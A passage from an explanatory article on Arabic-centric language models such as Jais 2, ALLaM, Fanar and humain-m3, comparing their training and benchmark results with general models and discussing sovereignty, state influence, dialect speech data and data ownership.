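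4. It then continued pretraining on selected Arabic texts and machine-written textbooks. Half of this stage was replay.
5. It trained the models on more than 20 million requests with answers. Some came from pairs of translated sentences, which the team turned into requests such as asking how a person from Riyadh would say something.
6. Finally, it used 200,000 pairs of better and worse answers to make the better answer in each pair more probable.

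The team had tested the alternative to the third step. When Arabic made up 80% of the last tenth, a small model's average Arabic score rose only from 42.5% to 43.0%, and its English got slightly worse. The team also compared three collections of English web pages and picked the one that led to the best results in Arabic.

In the last step, a frontier model judged which answer was better. So a model meant to reflect Arab culture learned some of its preferences from a general model, presumably a foreign one.

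A rule of thumb gives a rough idea of the computing cost. Training takes about six calculations per parameter per token:

```
6 × 70 billion parameters × 2.2 trillion tokens ≈ 9 × 10²³ calculations
```

If one NVIDIA H100 chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second, the Jais training run would take roughly 640,000 chip-hours, or about $1.6 million at $2.50 per chip-hour. The Jais team used Cerebras machines, so its actual cost was different, and the estimate leaves out experiments, salaries and data. Still, many governments could afford one such run. Keeping a skilled team together to build later models is probably harder.

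### How good is Jais 2?

Jais 2 did better than the open models its developers compared it with. They used six Arabic tests from a public ranking. One of these, MadinahQA, covers Arabic language and grammar, and the last column shows the average without it:

| Model | Average of six tests | MadinahQA | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 2 70B | 79.4% | 87.9% | 77.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 74.2% | 72.7% | 74.5% |
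| Falcon-H1 34B (Abu Dhabi) | 73.0% | 72.6% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 71.2% | 58.5% | 73.7% |

Much of Jais 2 70B's lead comes from grammar. On a human translation of the MMLU exam, which mostly tests knowledge, it scored 68.2%, below Qwen's 72.1%.

Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 date from 2024, so this was not a comparison with the best models of 2026. The scoring may also have been unfair to some models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b averaged only 28.6%, although it answered 74.1% of the Arabic questions correctly on a different exam. The ranking's method apparently doesn't suit models like this one, which normally reason before they answer.

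Jais 2 also has a context window of only 8,192 tokens, too small for a long contract or a long textbook chapter.

The translation results are a good test of the claim that local models know the dialects better. They use BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely the wording matches a human translation:

| Translation | Jais 2 8B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews, Egyptian into English | 30.1 | 25.2 |
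| Interviews, English into Egyptian | 15.4 | 11.9 |
| Other texts, Egyptian into English | 16.0 | 21.2 |
| Other texts, English into Najdi | 3.1 | 8.1 |

Jais, a small model that a school could run, did better than GPT-5 on the interviews. But Jais had been trained on nearly 5,000 sentences from the same collection, so it had already been exposed to those translators' usual phrasing, and GPT-5 did better on the other texts.

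### ALLaM, Fanar and Falcon Arabic

Further training can improve a general model's Arabic. The 9-billion-parameter version of Fanar, from a research institute in Qatar, started as Google's Gemma 2 9B. On the six tests that the Jais team used, Gemma 2 9B averaged 55.2% and Fanar 69.0%. Google's next generation, Gemma 3, made up most of that difference without a special Arabic version, reaching 66.8%, although at 12 billion parameters it was also somewhat bigger.

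The Saudi government's data and AI authority started developing the ALLaM models, which now belong to the state-owned company HUMAIN. Some versions began as Meta's Llama 2. The developers trained a 7-billion-parameter version from scratch, first on English and then on a mixture of English and Arabic. That version averaged 67.3% on the same tests. A larger version runs the company's chatbot, HUMAIN Chat, according to Arab News' *How Saudi Arabia’s Humain is pushing Arabic AI to the global frontier*.

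To build Falcon Arabic, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi added about 32,000 Arabic tokens to its own general model. Hakim Hacid, the institute's chief researcher, told Alomar in *Why every Arab country is racing to build its own large language* that the model was trained on native Arabic text in MSA and the dialects. He thinks this helps it capture tone and cultural context that general models often miss.

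### Saudi Arabia commissions a Chinese model

In September 2026 HUMAIN (2026) announced humain-m3, an Arabic model it had commissioned from the Chinese company MiniMax. MiniMax continued pretraining its own open-weight model, M3, on more than a trillion tokens of text originally written in Arabic, according to the version of the announcement published by GDN Online. That is more Arabic than Jais 2 used, though the two models' tokenisers may split the same text into different numbers of tokens.

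The humain-m3 model has 428 billion parameters, about six times as many as the larger Jais 2 model. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its parameters for each token and runs faster than its size suggests. HUMAIN reports that it had the highest average score of the frontier models tested on seven public Arabic benchmarks. HUMAIN at first offered only a preview and planned to release the weights in October, after safety training.

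HUMAIN gets a strong general model and pays only for the Arabic part, so the arrangement combines waiting with building. *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model* (Liu, 2026) quotes Chen Jing, a Chinese technology analyst, as saying that open models let latecomers build their own national AI at a manageable cost. The article appeared in a Chinese state newspaper, which has an interest in saying so, but the argument is reasonable. Fanar got its 14 points in the same way.

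Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) reports that Saudi Arabia is deepening its AI ties with China while also pursuing big American partnerships. HUMAIN has also agreed to build models with Canada's Cohere and will set aside at least 50 megawatts of computing capacity for Cohere's work, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN, Cohere to build Arabic AI models*.

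### What the rankings show

Whether Arabic-centric models outperform general ones depends on which models and subjects a ranking includes. In December 2025, Stanford University and the company Arabic.AI published a ranking based on seven Arabic benchmarks, including school exams, grammar, safety and questions about a given text. In *HELM Arabic*, Mai, Taleb and Elhagry report that Arabic.AI's own model, LLM-X, came first. The best open-weight model was Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, a general model, which scored 0.786 out of 1. The open-weight Arabic-centric models, including ALLaM and an early version of Jais, did worse than the general ones.

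This is weak evidence against Arabic-centric models. The newest one tested came out in October 2024, more than a year earlier, and Jais 2 was not included. LLM-X's first place also calls for some caution, because its maker helped produce the ranking. The researchers publish every prompt and answer, so outsiders can at least check the scores.

They also switched off reasoning and left out models that can't work without it, so the ranking doesn't show how well the strongest models perform in normal use.

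Because of a bug, the first version gave models some ArabicMMLU and MadinahQA questions without the text the questions were about. Mai and colleagues corrected this in June 2026 and report that some scores changed slightly. The 0.786 above is from before the correction.

A second ranking, *HELM Arabic Enterprise* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, 2026), covers office work. It tested models on writing business articles, answering finance questions and applying UAE law. LLM-X came first again, with 0.826, and Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B was third, with 0.738. The Arabic-centric open models trailed again, but Middle East AI News' *Stanford, Arabic.AI launch Arabic Enterprise AI benchmark* notes that they were still old releases.

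The fairest test of Jais 2 is a ranking from April 2026, described in Hugging Face's *QIMMA قِمّة ⛰*. The institute that makes the Falcon models runs it, but none of its own models is in the top ten. The ranking combines 14 tests. These are the top three models, with Karnak coming from an Egyptian research centre:

| | Qwen3.5 397B | Karnak | Jais 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 14 tests | 68.1 | 66.2 | 65.8 |
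| ArabicMMLU (school exams) | 77.5 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| ArabCulture (daily life and customs) | 61.8 | 53.5 | 83.2 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 67.7 | 33.5 | 19.5 |
| Average without the two programming tests | 67.4 | 69.1 | 71.5 |

Jais 2 ranks third overall, but it would rank first among the current top ten if programming were excluded. Qwen is the better choice for a developer who wants an Arabic coding assistant, while a museum or newspaper might do better with Jais.

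The culture scores exaggerate Jais 2's lead, though. A smaller Qwen3.5 model scored only 37.8 on that test, while the older Qwen2.5 32B scored 75.8. A new model is unlikely to know only half as much about Arab customs as an older one, so the scoring method probably disadvantages the Qwen3.5 models. Llama 3.3, which scored 78.1, is a better comparison, and Jais 2 leads it by five points.

The ranking only includes models that anyone can download, so it can't show whether Jais 2 beats Gemini or Claude on culture. The evidence so far suggests that a new Arabic-centric model can beat open general models of similar size on Arabic subjects, but there's no good evidence that it beats the best commercial ones.

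### Reasons for a local model besides scores

A ministry or hospital that doesn't want to send its records to a foreign company can run a model in its own country, but the model doesn't have to be Arabic-centric. A general open-weight model in a Riyadh data centre keeps the records in Saudi Arabia just as well. HUMAIN seems to be preparing for this. Alhamawi (2026), in *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027*, reports that an open-weight model with 3 trillion parameters, the largest in the world, would be available in Saudi Arabia in December.

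Cost is a stronger argument for small Arabic-focused models than for large ones. On the six tests above, Jais 2 8B averaged 72.4%, compared with 66.8% for Gemma 3 12B, so a school with one modest computer would get more accurate Arabic from the smaller model. The larger Jais 2, however, uses all 70 billion of its parameters for every token, while Qwen3.5 397B uses 17 billion, so Jais 2 needs about four times as much calculation per token. Qwen needs far more memory.

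Local companies are also more willing to work on dialects. Egypt's Intella spent 18 months building a dialect dataset with native speakers, its chief executive told Alomar. It uses the data to adapt small models for banks, phone companies and government services, and it makes its own speech recogniser. Investors led by Prosus Ventures had just put $12.5 million into the company. Better Egyptian or Iraqi speech recognition is worth the expense to a company whose customers are all Arab, while Apple has to weigh it against many other projects.

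The strongest argument concerns control, because a foreign company can raise its prices, withdraw a model or ignore complaints about its Iraqi Arabic. Hacid told Alomar that AI sovereignty means having insight into and ownership of everything from the data and computers to the training. Downloading a model's weights solves part of the problem, since nobody can take them back, but someone still has to know how to retrain the model when it makes mistakes. Engineers learn this by building a model from scratch. A government that commissions its model from MiniMax learns less, unless its own staff take part in the work.

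### Duplicated effort, ageing and state influence

The UAE has Jais and Falcon, Saudi Arabia has ALLaM and humain-m3, Qatar has Fanar and Egypt has Karnak. Each team has to collect and clean Arabic web pages, and most also translate English examples. Open weights let other developers reuse a finished model, but anyone training a new one has to gather the text again. The projects also compete for a small number of specialists. An investor told Alomar that Gulf companies are recruiting many of Jordan and Lebanon's AI engineers, which leaves fewer people to work on Levantine Arabic at home.

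Some duplication is useful. With only one Arabic model, nobody could compare its data choices with another team's, and speakers of a dialect it handled badly would have no alternative. But six teams that all concentrate on MSA and the Gulf dialects don't give a Sudanese speaker much choice.

Models also go out of date quickly. In the Stanford rankings, Arabic-centric models that were more than a year old did worse than general ones. A ministry that builds a service on a local model must be sure that someone will pay for the next version. General models go out of date just as fast, but their makers replace them because they have customers worldwide.

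Government control of a model can harm its users. Saudi crown prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs HUMAIN, according to the Chinese business report *沙特基于MiniMax M3推出阿拉伯语大模型* (Liu, 2026). When the company launched HUMAIN Chat, it promised that the app would comply with Saudi rules (*Saudi-backed Humain rolls out Arabic-focused AI platform*, Arab Times, 2025). Neither fact proves that the app gives slanted answers. But Saudi courts have imprisoned people for posts critical of the government, so a user has reason to doubt that the app would answer freely about the royal family or keep her questions private.

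Foreign models have similar problems. Chinese law requires chatbots to follow the government's line on political subjects, and some of that slant may remain in humain-m3 even after training on a trillion tokens of Arabic. American companies decide for themselves what their models may say about Gaza or religion. Researchers could measure these influences by asking each model the same few hundred political and historical questions in Arabic and publishing the answers. This is easiest with open-weight models, because the developer can't quietly change them during the test.

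### Paying for data that everyone can use

Dialect recordings stay useful for longer than models do. Developers can use the same recordings to train a speech recogniser this year and another in 2030. Sharing the data also removes the need to choose between local and foreign models, because Google, HUMAIN and a student in Khartoum can all train on it.

*Mind the (Language) Gap*, a Stanford white paper, recommends public investment in AI for low-resource languages, research done with the people who speak them, and fair rules on who owns the data. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, by researchers led by Cohere's Aidan Peppin, asks governments to support multilingual datasets and research, and developers to be open about which languages their models can handle. Cohere sells multilingual models, so it would benefit from free data, though its competitors would too.

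Schlaepfer wants the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance to take up the language gap. The dialogue is a forum for discussion, so it could help countries agree on which dialects to record first and in what format. Governments, companies or foundations would still have to pay for the recordings.

One African project gives an idea of the cost. African Next Voices recorded 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages with a $2.2 million grant from the Gates Foundation, the BBC reported in 2025. That is about $244 an hour. At the same price, 500 hours in each of 17 Arabic dialects would cost:

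```
17 × 500 hours × $244 ≈ $2.1 million
```

This is less than a fifth of what Intella raised in a single funding round. Much smaller collections can also help. NVIDIA nearly halved its errors with 134 hours of Saudi speech, which would cost about $33,000 at this price. The grant may not have covered all of the African project's costs, though, and recording in Yemen or Sudan during a war would certainly be more expensive and more dangerous. But even if the true cost were five times as high, a decent speech collection for every Arabic dialect would cost about $10 million.

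Even if data collection is well funded, a speech recogniser trained only on students reading prepared sentences will fail on a farmer who calls about a late payment. The recordings would need to include old and young people, phone calls, background noise and, in the Maghreb, sentences that mix Arabic with French. The transcripts should also list acceptable alternative spellings.

Governments already own other material that would help, such as laws, school textbooks and official forms. In the enterprise ranking, the best score on questions about UAE law was 0.495 when models had to answer from memory, and 0.99 when they could read the relevant law. For legal questions, publishing every law as clean, searchable text would probably help more than training another model. It would also be much cheaper, and the text would be easy to update when the law changed.

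### Better tests for everyone

Developers also need shared tests. For the April 2026 ranking, two language models checked every question and native speakers reviewed the disputed ones. Of ArabicMMLU's 14,163 questions, 436 (about 3%) were removed for faults such as wrong answers. In the Arabic version of a programming test, 145 of the 164 tasks had to be reworded. Other developers can now use the corrected versions instead of repeating the work.

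Public tests become less reliable, however, when their questions end up in training data. The Arabic ranking AraGen deals with this by keeping its current questions secret and publishing them when it moves on to a new set. Its published set has only 279 questions, which experts selected by hand, so the method is affordable. A dialect speech test could work the same way, with a few hours of unpublished recordings per dialect. Companies would then have to report separate error rates for Iraqi and Algerian instead of one figure for "Arabic".

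### Who owns a community's language?

Rich companies can also profit from free data at the expense of the people who supplied it. The best-known dispute is in New Zealand, where Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, asked people to record themselves reading Māori sentences and collected more than 300 hours in ten days. It then refused to sell the recordings to an American company, Wired reported in 2021. Te Hiku argued that foreign companies would use the recordings to sell the language back to the Māori. It lets others use the data only for projects that benefit the Māori.

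Restrictions like this protect a community's interests, but they also keep the data from the companies whose products most people use. If Google can't train on a language, Android phones will probably continue to handle it poorly. The Nwulite Obodo licence, which African researchers and lawyers drew up for language data, is a compromise. Its terms are easier for users in developing countries than for companies from rich ones, which may have to provide something in return.

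It is harder to say who should decide about Arabic. Te Hiku has close ties to the people it recorded, but no organisation can speak for 100 million Egyptians. In practice, broadcasters, companies and governments own Arabic speech data. The Saudi television recordings belong to the state, and the actors and guests in them presumably never expected their voices to train a speech recogniser. Nour Al Hassan, the founder of Arabic.AI, told Alomar that the region needs data with cleared rights and many more native speakers to rate models' answers. Her company would benefit from both, but she's right that unclear rights discourage careful developers from using the data and leave it to careless ones.

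For Arabic dialects, a workable arrangement would be to pay speakers properly at the time of recording, tell them that companies may use their voices for training, and forbid anyone to imitate their voices. The recordings could then be free for everyone. Amazigh and Nubian have few speakers, and others have often made decisions about these languages for them. A licence under the community's control makes more sense there, even if big companies take longer to support the language as a result.
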